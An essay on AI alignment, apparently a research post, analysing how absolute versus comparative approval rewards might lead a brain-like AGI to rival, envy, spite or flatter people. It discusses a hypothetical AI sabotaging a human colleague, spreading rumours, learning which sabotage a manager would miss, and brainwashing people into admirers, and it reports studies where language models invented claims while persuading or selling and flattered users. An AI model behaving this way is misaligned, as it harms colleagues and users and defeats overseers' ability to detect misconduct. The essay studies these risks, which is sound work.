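When the AI sees the human receive 9, it gets no reward, but its expectation for its own turn rises from 6 to 9, so its prediction error is δ = 0 + 9 − 6 = 3. If the manager then gives it 6 as usual, δ = 6 + 0 − 9 = −3. This disappointment cancels the earlier positive error, just as the extra rewards cancel in potential-based shaping. Even an AI that valued its prediction errors would gain nothing overall by preventing the human's praise. If this keeps happening, the AI will learn that her praise doesn't predict its own, and both errors will fade.

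People don't always take a colleague's success so calmly. Byrnes replied to the reader who cited Tesser that envy is a craving for something on your mind but out of reach, like Sally's juice, and that this craving can make Sally seem like an enemy.

This reply does preserve the absolute reading of Approval Reward. The comparison weight inside the approval circuit can still be zero, because the frustration comes from outside the circuit and would be the same kind of reaction if you wanted juice instead of approval.

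If frustration is unpleasant in itself, the AI's total reward depends on what the colleague gets whenever her success makes the AI crave more, so the reward function as a whole is not absolute. Suppose the AI loses half a unit of reward for each unit by which her approval exceeds its own. With 6 for itself and 9 for her, its total is 6 − ½ × 3 = 4.5. If it discredits her, leaving 5 for itself and 4 for her, its total is 5. While the craving lasts, this is the same as the envy formula Hughes and colleagues gave their agents, and it provides the same motive for sabotage.

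Craving can end in two ways. If the AI could stop thinking about the human's 9, it would get its full 6, which is better than the 5 it would get from discrediting her. It could also conclude that 9 was never attainable, perhaps because she has a skill it lacks. Neither would help an agent with an innate comparison, which simply subtracts her approval. But it may not be easy to stop thinking about her 9, because knowing about her praise may be enough to produce the feeling, as with the spider behind you. Byrnes thinks people control their attention only partly.

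His account explains well the part of Tesser's finding that being outdone hurts more at something that matters to you. The success of someone who does the same work as you is good evidence of what you could have had, unlike a friend's prize in another field. It is less clear why friendship should make the feeling worse. Friends may be more alike and think about each other more often. If that is the reason, a stranger who was just as similar, and whom you thought about just as often, should provoke as much envy. If the friend still provoked more, the reader's suggestion that the friend–enemy parameter tracks other people's effect on your status would be more plausible.

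The reader also proposed an experiment in which people miss out on something because of another person's choice, bad luck or a general shortage. The reader expected frustration in every case but hostility only when somebody was to blame. Byrnes had trouble seeing what the results would show. To test his theory, researchers would need another case, in which someone misses out on something through bad luck and then watches a bystander enjoy it. Like Sally, the bystander has done nothing wrong, so if Byrnes is right, the bystander should also attract some hostility.

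For an AGI, the difference between learning and craving matters more than the origin of human envy. Programmers could hardly stop a capable AI from learning from other people's success, and would not want to. But they could leave out the frustration, as long as the AI doesn't need it for something else.

### When winning becomes the goal

A rivalry could also develop without frustration. Suppose the manager gives the AI 8 whenever it outperforms the human and 4 whenever it doesn't. A brain-like AGI would come to want things that reliably precede reward, as Bob came to want fine wine, so it might learn to want to be ahead. It can't tell from experience whether it should want victory or the higher approval that has always come with it.

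Although the reward is still absolute, the AI's desire is relative, and the AI can satisfy it by making the human do worse. This gives it a direct motive to harm her, unlike an AI that sabotages her only to win approval. An AI that wants victory for its own sake might sabotage her even if nobody would praise it for winning.

The reward could correct such a desire. Suppose the AI gets ahead by sabotage, and the manager finds out and gives it a reward of 4. With a learning rate of ½, the value it places on being ahead falls from 8 to 6. Two more such experiences lower it to 5 and then 4.5. But if the manager doesn't notice, he gives it 8, and the desire stays as strong. Approval therefore weakens only the kinds of rivalry that people detect. An AI with a good model of the world might predict the manager's anger without provoking it, but it could also predict which kinds of sabotage he would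 miss.

This argument is based on how learning works, and there is little direct evidence for it. A suitable experiment would reward each agent only for the approval it receives, in a setting where winners receive more, then test whether agents still try to win when winning brings no approval. In Kanchi's experiment, the language models that interfered with each other's work had instructions to pursue a relative score, so they didn't have to learn to compete.

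The nearest support comes from research on how people choose between symbols. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) proposes that people reward themselves for reaching a goal, in addition to any external reward. Someone whose goal is to pick the better of two symbols would feel successful after winning $18 if the other symbol paid $15, and unsuccessful after winning $21 if the other paid $24. A person who can adopt this goal can presumably also adopt the goal of being the best colleague.

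Wagner and colleagues found that their repetition model explained people's choices better than an account of this kind. Repetition isn't entirely reassuring either, because an AI that had competed with its colleagues hundreds of times might keep competing out of habit. That habit would at least be less flexible than a desire to win, since it wouldn't lead the AI to invent new ways of holding others back.

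### Why a designer might add comparison anyway

So far, comparison has been an unwanted side effect of learning. But it can also help an agent learn, and this gives programmers a reason to add it. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, gave simulated agents a reward with three parts:

*f* = *w*₁*r* + *w*₂(*r* − *Q*) + *w*₃(*r* − ρ)

Here *r* is the reward from the task. *Q* is the value the agent has learned to expect from its action, so the middle term produces habituation. The last term compares the reward with an aspiration level, ρ. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ set how much each term counts.

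The agents lived in a small grid with walls, poison and traps that were hard to leave, and received 1 point for each step on the square with food. Dubey and colleagues searched for the best weights and aspiration level for each task. They judged the agents only by the task reward collected, not by *f*.

| Task | Task reward only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
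| Food stays in one place | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Agent lands on a random square after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |

Comparison helped because it made the agents explore. With ρ = 0.95, an empty square gives the agent a reward of −0.95, so the agent learns a negative value for it. Squares it hasn't visited still have a value of 0, so it tries those next. Without comparison, visited and unvisited empty squares both have a value of 0, and the agent wanders at random until it finds the food. This is compatible with the baseline result, because subtracting a constant helped the agents find the best behaviour sooner without changing which behaviour was best in these tasks.

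Comparison also helped agents move on when the food disappeared. An agent that receives 1 point at every step and hardly discounts the future (γ = 0.99) eventually values the food square at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With an aspiration level of 0.95, it receives only 0.05 per step and values the square at 5. When the food moves, it has much less to unlearn, and each step on the empty square gives it a reward of −0.95. Habituation lowers the square's value further, to about 1, which is why combining comparison and habituation worked best in this task.

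The best aspiration level depends on the task. It was 0.9 when the food stayed in one place, but only 0.05 when the agents landed on a random square after each meal. In a larger grid, where food was harder to find, some agents with comparison began to avoid the food. Eating sent them back to squares they had learned to dislike, so one agent took three steps to reach food that was one step away. Adding habituation prevented this, because when an agent expects a square to be bad and nothing happens there, the outcome is better than it expected.

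Comparison could also lower what Dubey and colleagues loosely call happiness. They mean the value of *f* that the agent receives, which may or may not be related to how the agent feels. When agents chose among ten options that were almost equally good, comparison made them less happy without improving their choices. When the options kept changing, the best strategy was to raise the aspiration level continually. Agents that did so collected 34,609 points, against 32,220 without comparison, but their happiness kept falling.

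Language models may explore more for a similar reason. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that models tried more options when rewards were negative than when rewards were positive, although the two versions of the task were formally equivalent. The study repeated its tests only a few times, so this result is tentative.

Programmers can make an agent explore without using comparison. On a task with ten options and fixed average payouts, agents without comparison scored 4,384, and the best agents with comparison scored 4,796. A standard method that favours options the agent is uncertain about scored 4,876. Comparison beat that method after a sudden change, which the method isn't designed to handle. All of Dubey's agents were much simpler than a brain-like AGI, which could use its model of the world to plan what to explore.

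Evolution may also have favoured comparison because it helps a creature with a limited range of feelings make good choices, as economists including Luis Rayo and Gary Becker (2007) have argued. Dubey and colleagues summarise this kind of argument as follows: happiness has a lowest and a highest level, and people can't notice very small differences in it. Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 10, and you notice only differences of at least 1. If the scale has to cover results from 0 to 100, the difference between 62 and 68 comes to only 0.6, so you can't feel it. If your results can realistically lie only between 60 and 70, and your happiness adapts to that range, the same difference comes to 6. Other people's results are a good guide to what is realistic, so such a creature would benefit from watching them.

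The argument is weaker for an AI, since a computer can store rewards precisely enough to tell 62 from 68 without rescaling them. Dubey and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on such limits, so it carries over to AI more easily, but it supports comparison with a standard rather than with a person. The researchers set the aspiration level themselves, and their agents couldn't change it. They mention that an agent could learn the level from its peers, but they didn't test this. If programmers set ρ to the approval a colleague currently receives, the AI might explore just as well, but it could also reach its aspiration level by reducing that approval.

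## How comparison can return through the social world

The formula for Approval Reward doesn't limit how much of it a group can collect. If ten people all admired one another, each would have nine admirers, and nobody would have to lose. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI safety, asked Byrnes why people don't form such groups. If nothing stopped these groups from forming, agents with a purely absolute reward would have little reason to compete.

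Besides arguing that people come to take a reliable admirer for granted, Byrnes answered that showing admiration means giving up other things you want. Suppose you want to talk about trains and Zoe wants to talk about dinosaurs. If she spends an hour on trains, that is good evidence that she admires (or fears) you, because she would rather talk about dinosaurs. But you can't both give way at the same time, and the more Zoe gives way, the more she has to neglect her other drives, such as hunger and curiosity.

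Wei Dai then asked why people don't develop the same interests, since trains and dinosaurs have little practical use. Byrnes replied with a story about two eight-year-olds. Joey has read a book about trains and Billy one about dinosaurs, and each longs to tell the other a cool fact and see his excited face. If they had read the same book, neither would have anything new to tell, and both would be worse off.

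These answers explain why admiring someone means giving something up, but not why the total amount of admiration should be fixed. Joey and Billy can take turns talking. If they have twenty minutes and whoever is talking gets 1 unit of approval a minute, they get 20 units between them however they divide the time. If they find better facts and get 2 units a minute, they get 40 units in the same twenty minutes. Some admiration also requires no giving way, as when people admire a mathematician they will never meet.

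Wei Dai's question is harder to answer for AIs. Two programs could exchange praise thousands of times a second without getting hungry, and they would get bored only if their programmers had made boredom possible. Praise that takes no effort is normally weak evidence of admiration, but AIs that could inspect each other's internal states might not need effort as evidence. So a mutual admiration society of AIs seems possible, unless they are rewarded only for the approval of humans, who have limited time.

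### Who gets to lead

Byrnes develops the point about giving way in *Social status part 1/2*. When two people want different things, he says, one of them often "mostly leads" and the other "mostly follows". In his simplified model, they choose whatever scores highest on a weighted average of their preferences:

*U* = *w* × *U*(Alice) + (1 − *w*) × *U*(Beth)

Here *w* is Alice's share of the lead, and Beth has the rest. In his example, they have to order food for a meeting.

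| | Pizza | Sushi |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's preference | 3 | 4 |
| Beth's preference | 5 | 2 |
| Average if they are equals (*w* = 0.5) | **4** | 3 |
| Average if Alice is the boss (*w* = 0.9) | 3.2 | **3.8** |

If Alice and Beth share the lead equally, Beth's strong preference for pizza outweighs Alice's mild preference for sushi. Alice gets sushi once her share of the lead exceeds 75%.

Alice's and Beth's shares of the lead always add up to 100%, so Alice can lead more only if Beth leads less. Byrnes thinks this is partly why people call status zero-sum, though he notes that "constant-sum" would be more accurate. If both want 60%, the total is 120%, and they will clash. In *Social status part 2/2* he adds that they will also clash if Alice wants 90% and Beth wants 20%, although Beth isn't trying to lead more than Alice. He imagines a mother who gingerly suggests that her thirty-year-old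 daughter should break up with her girlfriend. The mother is asking for perhaps 10% of the lead, but the daughter thinks she is entitled to all of it.

People can fight over who leads without caring about rank, if the shares of leading they want add up to more than 100%. If the shares add up to less, they keep deferring to each other. Byrnes mentions the rare case in which two very polite people end up doing something neither of them wanted.

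The contest between Alice and Beth disappears if they want the same thing, because when *U*(Alice) and *U*(Beth) are identical, the weighted average is the same whatever *w* is. Two engineers who both want a bridge to stand may disagree about how to build it, but if one turns out to be right, the other loses only the credit.

This is a crude model of how people negotiate, and it assumes that we can measure Alice's and Beth's wishes on one scale. If we counted Alice's in units a thousand times smaller, they would order sushi even as equals. Byrnes replies that people compare the strength of one another's wishes all the time, and that this is good enough. Still, the model shows that the contest comes from the agents' other desires. An AI that wanted only approval wouldn't care what was for lunch and would lose nothing by following.

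### Credit and attention

An AGI might still care who gets credit for helping. In another of Byrnes's examples, a visiting chief executive emails Alice and Beth to ask where to eat, and each knows an excellent pizza place. Both want to be the one who answers, because the executive will be grateful to whoever does. Byrnes points out that this gratitude is partly misplaced, since the executive would have eaten just as well without that person's help. A difference reward would count only what Alice's answer added, so she would gain nothing by answering first if Beth would have given equally good advice.

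People even compete to be generous. Friends in a restaurant sometimes fight over who gets to pay the bill, although each would rather keep the money. They all want the others to think well of them, and there is only one bill to pay.

In cases like these, an absolute reward loses much of its advantage. Suppose the manager has a fixed amount of approval, *K*, to divide between the AI and its human colleague, so that *a* + *b* = *K*. We can then replace *b* with *K* − *a* in the relative reward:

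*a* − λ*b* = *a* − λ(*K* − *a*) = (1 + λ)*a* − λ*K*

The AI can't change λ*K*, and multiplying *a* by a positive number doesn't change which action is best. So when the AI chooses between ways of dividing a fixed total, it makes the same choice with an absolute reward as with any positive comparison weight, and nobody could tell from its choices which reward it had.

The two rewards create different incentives when the total amount of approval can change. If the manager gives each of them 5 more units of approval, the AI with the absolute reward gains 5, while one with λ = 1 gains nothing. The first AI therefore has a reason to look for a second audience, or to save the manager time so that he can read more of everybody's work.

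Economists often model contests by dividing a prize in proportion to what each side puts in. If the manager divides 12 units of attention in this way, and the AI's work has quality *x* and the human's has quality *y*, the AI receives

*a* = 12*x* / (*x* + *y*)

When their work is equally good, each gets 6. The AI can raise its share to 8 by doubling the quality of its own work or by halving the quality of hers. An AI with an absolute reward would pick whichever was easier, unless it also cared about her or expected somebody to find out.

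How often comparison returns this way depends on what is scarce. A firm with one vacancy can promote only one person, and a manager can read only so many reports in a week. But he can praise two good reports as warmly as one, and in that case neither author has a reason to spoil the other's work.

### Is esteem comparative by nature?

According to an old line of thought, this last example is too optimistic, because admiration is a comparison. Thomas Hobbes argued in *De Cive* (1642) that glory, like honour, belongs to nobody if everybody has it. Robert Nozick made a similar argument about self-esteem in the chapter on equality and envy in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, a man in an isolated village can sink 15 basketball shots out of 150, while his neighbours can sink only one. He thinks he is very good until Jerry West, a professional star, comes along. Nozick also observes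 that people take no pride in having an opposable thumb, because everyone has one. In *The Economy of Esteem* (2004), the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit also treat esteem as partly comparative, and as a scarce good that people compete for.

If they are right, programmers can't prevent comparison from affecting an AI by leaving it out of the reward function, because the people who give approval make comparisons themselves. The manager would be less impressed by the AI's report after reading a better one, so the AI would receive less approval, even though its reward depended only on that approval.

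But Nozick's example mainly shows that people need others to know what counts as good, which doesn't always give them a reason to hold others back. Suppose people's esteem for an AI equals its performance minus the average performance of its peers. Lowering one peer's performance by 10 units raises that esteem by 5 if the AI has two peers, but by only 0.01 if it has a thousand, so in a large group it has little reason to sabotage anyone. If people compare the AI with what others achieved last year, the baseline result applies. The danger is greatest in small groups whose members compare themselves with one another, as in many workplaces.

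People can also approve of others by a standard that everyone could meet, such as passing a driving test. Nozick could answer that such standards tend to rise, and indeed few adults today are admired for being able to read. Gratitude and affection are better counterexamples. You can be grateful to the doctor who cured you even if every other doctor in town could have done the same, and parents can love a second child without loving the first one less. Approval Reward covers these feelings as well as admiration, so even if esteem is always comparative, approval as a whole isn't.

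In a 1977 article, the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished the respect that people owe to every person from the respect that someone earns by merit. Everybody can have the first kind in full because nobody has to earn it. That would also make it a poor reward for training an AI, which could learn nothing from receiving the same respect whatever it did.

Nozick's own remedy was variety, since more people can find something valued that they do well at if people disagree about what matters. Even if every contest is zero-sum, the total across contests depends on how much each person cares about each one. Suppose Alice beats Beth at chess and Beth beats Alice at cooking, and that a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. If they care equally about both contests, each ends up with 0. If each cares three times as much about the contest she wins, each ends up with 3 − 1 = 2.

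An agent that wants approval needs a niche that somebody else cares about too. Dividing an audience into niches doesn't increase the total time it has to give, but it does reduce the number of direct rivals, and some evidence suggests that this matters. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated an online marketplace in which language models wrote the product listings for real brands. The models invented almost no product features when their product was distinctive. They invented many more when several sellers offered much the same thing, because the true descriptions were then nearly identical and a listing could stand out only by adding claims. These sellers deceived buyers but didn't attack one another, so the study supports only part of the argument for niches.

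### Ranking answers without making rivals

Comparison also enters AI training in a way that looks like rivalry and usually isn't. Developers often ask people to read two answers from a language model and choose the better one, since most people find this easier than giving each answer a mark. The developers then need to turn these choices into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

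*P*(A beats B) = *e*^*s*(A) / (*e*^*s*(A) + *e*^*s*(B)) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*s*(A) − *s*(B)))

Here *s* is the score of an answer. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. The prediction is the same if the scores are 7 and 6, because it depends only on the difference between them.

A second program, called a reward model, learns to score answers in the way that best fits the choices people made. The developers then use it to train the language model, which receives the score of its own answer as its reward. This reward is absolute, even though the scores were learned from comparisons. An answer that scores 2 gets a reward of 2, however good any other answer is. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, but it is a baseline the language model can't affect.

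Developers could instead reward the model directly for beating another answer. Suppose its answer scores 1 and the other scores 2, so it wins 27% of the time. It can raise this to 73% by improving its answer enough to score 3. If the other score is fixed, the model can only win more often by improving its own answer, so it has no reason to behave differently from a model with an absolute reward. But if it can change the other score, for example by persuading the judge that the other answer contains a mistake, it can also reach 73% by lowering that score to 0.

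Some training methods compare a model only with itself. GRPO, for example, has the model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt against the group's average, so nobody else's success can lower the model's score. A brain-like AGI might still learn to want victory for its own sake, but ranking its answers against each other doesn't create that desire.

### Competing for an audience

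The training signal can also come from an audience's choices. El and Zou trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the messages that most of a simulated audience preferred. The models wrote about real products, political candidates and news articles, with 1,024 of each for training and another 1,024 of each for testing. GPT-4o-mini played all twenty audience members, each with a different life story. The audience members also commented on the messages, and in a second version of the method, El and Zou trained the models to predict those comments as well.

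With the second version, the trained models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of comparisons with the same models before training. El and Zou asked real people in one case, and they also favored the trained model, choosing the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 pairs (56%). The table shows the percentage of messages in which another model, GPT-4o, detected a problem before and after this training.

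| Problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populism in campaign messages | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

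Some of the invented details were small. One pitch said that a sports watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The models did this even though their instructions told them to stay truthful.

Most of the increases are large only in relative terms. The first version of the training raised Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales by 57%, but only from about nine pitches in a thousand to fourteen. It hardly made the pitches more popular, so in this case the deception didn't bring success. GPT-4o matched human annotators on 88 of 100 test examples, which is good, but with rates this low, even rare mistakes could matter. It is also debatable whether populism belongs on a list of harms.

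The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the life stories with details such as age, education and income, the trained models still became more persuasive, and misrepresentation and populism rose. But disinformation in campaign messages didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou attribute the harm to competition. To test this, they would have needed to train the same models on an audience's approval of single messages, without comparing them to other messages. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) later came close to this test in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They had small Qwen models play the prosecutor, with no opponent, in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, while another model played the juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, and its reward was essentially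 how much more likely the juror became to convict.

The models learned to deceive anyway. With a juror who was hard to convince, they went from about one invented claim per trial to more than six. They also used more coercive language, such as urging the juror to "update your belief". Some of the inventions may have been honest mistakes, since the models got worse during training at recognising that such claims were false. Wei and colleagues found that models also tended to succeed more when they used honest tactics such as logical argument, but the reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics. When the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward for each misleading or coercive tactic, the models used less than half as many, but were also much less persuasive than without the penalty.

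An agent can win approval by saying false things, just as it can convince an audience that a defendant is guilty. So an absolute reward for an audience's reaction can be enough to teach deception, even without rivals. Rivals can make the problem worse, as the comparison of sellers with and without a distinctive product showed. *Toolflation* (2026) reports that AI sellers distorted a market for software tools even though their instructions mentioned neither rivals nor honesty.

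In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied a contest with a single prize. Two AI bidders competed for a client's contract, then rewrote their own strategies based on what had happened. When the instructions allowed deception, Qwen3-Max raised its share of wins from 12% to 56% by rewriting its strategy, and its bids contained more false claims. But competition didn't make honest bidders dishonest, because all six models had already deceived the client in at least 84% of single bids, before any rewriting and without being told they could.

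Training doesn't always have a large effect either. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a model that deceived customers in 21% of cases. The rate rose only to 23–25% after training that favoured the business, and fell to 17% or 18% after training that favoured honesty.

An audience can discourage lying if it remembers past lies. In the marketplace that Yang and colleagues built, AI buyers usually preferred a listing with invented features to an honest one, so lying increased sales in the short run. The researchers then let customers' complaints lower a seller's star rating, which reduced its sales. This alone barely changed what the sellers wrote. But sellers invented far less when they also received a note, just after their rating dropped, asking them to reconsider what they had been doing. In the two models that lied most,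 the share of added features that were false fell by about 60 percentage points. The note never mentioned honesty, and sellers whose ratings couldn't fall kept inventing features. The sellers were protecting their sales, so buyers could rely on their honesty only where someone was likely to notice a lie and complain.

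## How each kind of agent would treat humans

In the running example, the human colleague is the AI's rival for praise, the manager judges them both, and a customer who uses their product is a bystander. The AI might sabotage a rival, gain control over what a judge thinks, or neglect a bystander. Its reward affects which of these it has reason to do.

### Whom a relative agent compares itself with

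A relative reward is the approval an AI receives minus the approval someone else receives, and the programmers have to choose who that is. If they choose a human colleague, the AI competes with her and has a motive to discredit her. If they choose other AIs, the AI no longer competes with people, but the AIs may still spoil one another's work and leave the customer with a worse product. Comparing an AI with its own copies isn't obviously safer, because the agents that interfered with each other's software releases in Kanchi's experiment were copies of the same model.

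The kind of comparison matters more as an AI's lead over people grows. Suppose people's approval of the AI has risen to 100, while their approval of a human expert is still 8. An AI that only wants to rank first gains nothing by lowering her approval. Neither does an AI with the envy in Hughes's apple-picking games, because that envy ends once the agent has caught up. But if the reward is *a* − λ*b*, the AI still gains λ for every unit of approval she loses, so it has a reason to lower her approval however large its lead is.

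A relative agent can also gain by making the manager think better of it or worse of the colleague. With λ = ½, a false rumour that lowers the manager's approval of the colleague by 4 units adds 2 to the AI's reward, even if the manager thinks no better of the AI. An absolute agent may lie about its own work, but it has no reason to spread the rumour unless the colleague's loss somehow brings it more approval.

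### When people see another's gain as their loss

Studies of people give some idea of how an agent might behave if it believes that others can rise only at its expense. Patricia Andrews Fearon and Shai Davidai (2022) found that people who saw status as zero-sum had a stronger preference for dominance, but not for prestige. This makes some sense, because if respect is in fixed supply, you have to take it from somebody, and intimidation is one way to do that.

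Andrews Fearon later studied a more general zero-sum mindset with Friedrich Götz. Gates Cambridge's *What does it mean to see the world as a zero-sum competition?* describes evidence from more than 10,000 people in Belgium, India, Italy, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to UBC Psychology's *New research*, the mindset stifles cooperation even when working together would benefit everyone.

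These are beliefs about the world, not rewards, so an AI with an absolute reward could hold them too. If it wrongly believed the manager had a fixed amount of approval to give, it would treat the colleague as a rival until it learned otherwise.

Experiments in *The Vicious Cycle of Status Insecurity* suggest how such a belief can affect credit for shared work. Participants imagined that they had won a round of a start-up competition. Blake, a contestant in a different category whom they might still face in the final, had helped with their presentation. Some participants also read that they felt insecure and doubted that others believed in them. Everyone then wrote a victory speech. In a version with 646 business students, 48% of the control group mentioned Blake, compared with 27% of the insecure group.

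In another version, the researchers made people insecure by telling them that another round, with high stakes, was coming. These participants agreed somewhat more than the control group with statements such as "The more credit given to Blake, the less credit I receive", averaging 2.55 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.16. They still mostly disagreed, and the belief explained only part of the change in what they wrote. This version is also less reliable because more people in the control group failed an attention check and were excluded from the analysis.

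The belief was also wrong, at least in this setting. The researchers asked 232 business students to rate a fictional winner, Taylor, who either thanked Blake or took all the credit. Thanking Blake raised Taylor's status from 4.32 to 5.03 and Blake's from 4.50 to 4.88. But all the students had read that Blake helped, so a winner who didn't mention it may have looked ungrateful. An AI could avoid looking ungrateful by hiding its colleague's help from people who didn't know about it.

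Failing to thank somebody is a mild way to hold them back. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, tested a harsher one. They had 116 people, mostly students, win or lose money by betting in groups of four. Two members of each group could bet more in every round and later received a gift, only because their surnames came first in the alphabet. The favoured pair had about £11 each on average and the others about £6. Each person could then pay to destroy the others' money, without getting any of it. Depending on the session, destroying £1 cost 2p, 5p, 10p or 25p.

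In the main sessions, 62.5% of the participants destroyed somebody's money, and the average participant lost 48.7% of what they had earned. When it cost 25p to destroy £1, people destroyed less than at lower prices, but they were about as likely to destroy something. Somebody who pays 25p to destroy £1, and expects nothing else from it, behaves like an agent with a comparison weight of at least ¼.

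Envy explains only part of this. Richer people lost more, but the members who had received no gift cared mainly about whether the money was deserved. For each pound of undeserved money, they took away almost a pound, and they were much more lenient towards money won by betting. The favoured members targeted winnings more than gifts. Zizzo and Oswald suspect that these members expected an attack and retaliated in advance. In a questionnaire, one said they had attacked first because the other players were going to "fry" them.

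The set-up may have encouraged destruction, since the last stage offered little else to do. The rules also raised any negative balance to zero, so anyone who expected to lose everything could destroy others' money for free. This rule doesn't seem to have mattered much, because people who destroyed money went bankrupt about as often as people who didn't.

Any agent whose reward falls when another gains, human or AGI, has a reason to give something up to prevent the gain. Resentment of undeserved gifts probably depends on human instincts and a human upbringing, so an AGI would have it only if programmers copied those instincts or if it learned the attitude from people. Fear of attack could appear in any agent that expects others to be hostile, including one with an absolute reward.

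Human restraint might not carry over to an AGI either. The participants were anonymous and chose only once, but in ordinary life, someone who keeps destroying other people's gains soon meets resistance. An AGI might be too powerful for anyone to resist.

### How an AI could become spiteful

An AI that discredits a colleague to win more praise will stop if doing so no longer earns praise, but a spiteful AI would carry on. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a 2023 report from the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. The report also describes several ways training could produce spite.

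Competition during training is the most direct way to produce agents that like harming others. If developers keep only the agent with the highest score, an agent can survive by lowering the others' scores as well as by raising its own. An agent that likes harming others for its own sake may do well under this rule, and developers would then keep an agent with that trait. They can remove this pressure by selecting agents for their absolute performance. The distinction between absolute and relative therefore applies to how developers choose between agents as well as to the reward each agent receives.

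Spite can also help an agent because others know about it. If two agents are dividing something valuable and one would rather wreck it than accept a small share, the other will probably give in. Training that rewards good bargains could then favour agents that actually enjoy wrecking things, since their threats are easy to believe.

An AI could also learn spite from people, who often retaliate even when it doesn't benefit them. Human negotiators tend to overestimate how much their interests conflict, and an AI that learned from them might do the same.

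Finally, agents could become spiteful by accident, because some situations never come up in training. Suppose two agents cooperate because each would punish the other forever after a single betrayal. If neither ever betrays the other during training, the punishment never happens, so the agents never learn that it is excessive. The first betrayal might come from a human years later, and the agent might then punish that human forever.

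A spiteful agent loses less reward in a fight because the other side's loss partly offsets its own. If an AI with λ = ½ and a human each lose 4 units of approval in a quarrel, the AI loses only 4 − ½ × 4 = 2 units of reward. It may then reject a settlement that an agent indifferent to the human's loss would have accepted.

The Center on Long-Term Risk presents these as possibilities and has no experiments of its own to show how likely they are. It notes that a general wish to harm others is rare in humans, although vengefulness is everywhere. It isn't confident that developers could reduce spite in an AI whose goals had already gone wrong, but thinks some precautions are easy enough to be worth taking. One objection to reducing spite is that others might offer worse deals to an AI they know isn't spiteful. The group expects this effect to be small, partly because others may not know how spiteful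 the AI is.

Byrnes writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that an AGI without spite could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But leaving out a major human emotion might interfere with his circuit, which reads other people's feelings through the AI's own. He thinks an AGI may therefore need a very low level of spite, or spite only during training, unless programmers find another way for it to recognise feelings.

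### Admiration without a ceiling

An agent with an absolute approval reward has no reason to want a rival to do badly, but it always gains from more approval. It can look for more admirers, or try to make them admire it more often or more intensely. Among people, this soon reaches a limit, because nobody has unlimited time or can feel unlimited delight.

A sufficiently powerful AI might remove the limit. Byrnes worries that a superintelligence that wanted admiration would brainwash people into adoring fans, then alter their brains so that they could feel far more adulation than any human ever has. In the simplified formula for his circuit, the manager's pleasure of 4 gave the AI 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 units of reward. If the AI rebuilt the manager's brain so that he could feel a pleasure of 4,000, it would get 6,000 units. The AI could do this without disliking him, and adding Sympathy Reward might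 not stop it, because he would be delighted.

One limit might be that the AI, like people on Byrnes's account, would tire of reliable admirers. A fan who can't help adoring the AI is completely reliable, so his adoration should soon bring it little reward. But the AI might just move on to people it hadn't yet converted. Programmers might also leave out this tendency, especially if they wanted an AI that didn't tire of its users.

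How the AI treats its judges also depends on when it wants their approval. Suppose you ask it how to make the next generation of AIs safe. If it wants you to be pleased with its answer now, it will give you a plan that sounds good, whether or not it would work, which Byrnes calls sycophancy. He points out that experts on the subject often disagree, so at least some of them must find wrong plans convincing. If the AI wants you to be pleased eventually, it has a reason to take control of your mind and everything that could change it, which Byrnes calls brainwashing.

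He adds that an AI proud of being helpful could still flatter people, because it would learn what helpfulness is from them. Most people don't think it's kind or helpful to keep pressing someone who has asked to drop the subject, even if that person is making a serious mistake.

### Flattery in today's models

AI flattery is common, though nobody has observed an AI brainwashing people into adoring fans. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared how humans and 11 leading language models of the time responded to people who described something they had done. The models affirmed the users' actions 50% more than humans did. They affirmed them even when the users mentioned manipulating or deceiving somebody.

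The researchers then ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Talking to a flattering model made people less inclined to act for the good of others, but they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

The models are not brain-like AGIs, so the 50% figure is weak evidence of how often such an AGI would flatter. The finding about the participants applies more readily, because people like them would also judge the AGI. If people prefer an answer that is bad for them, any AI that learns from their approval has an incentive to give it, whatever algorithm it uses. Developers also have an incentive to build AI that gives such answers, since users come back to models that agree with them.

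The flattery also affected someone outside the conversation. When a model tells a user that he was right to deceive his sister, it gains his approval but may harm her. An absolute approval reward counts her reaction only if she finds out and the AI cares what she thinks.

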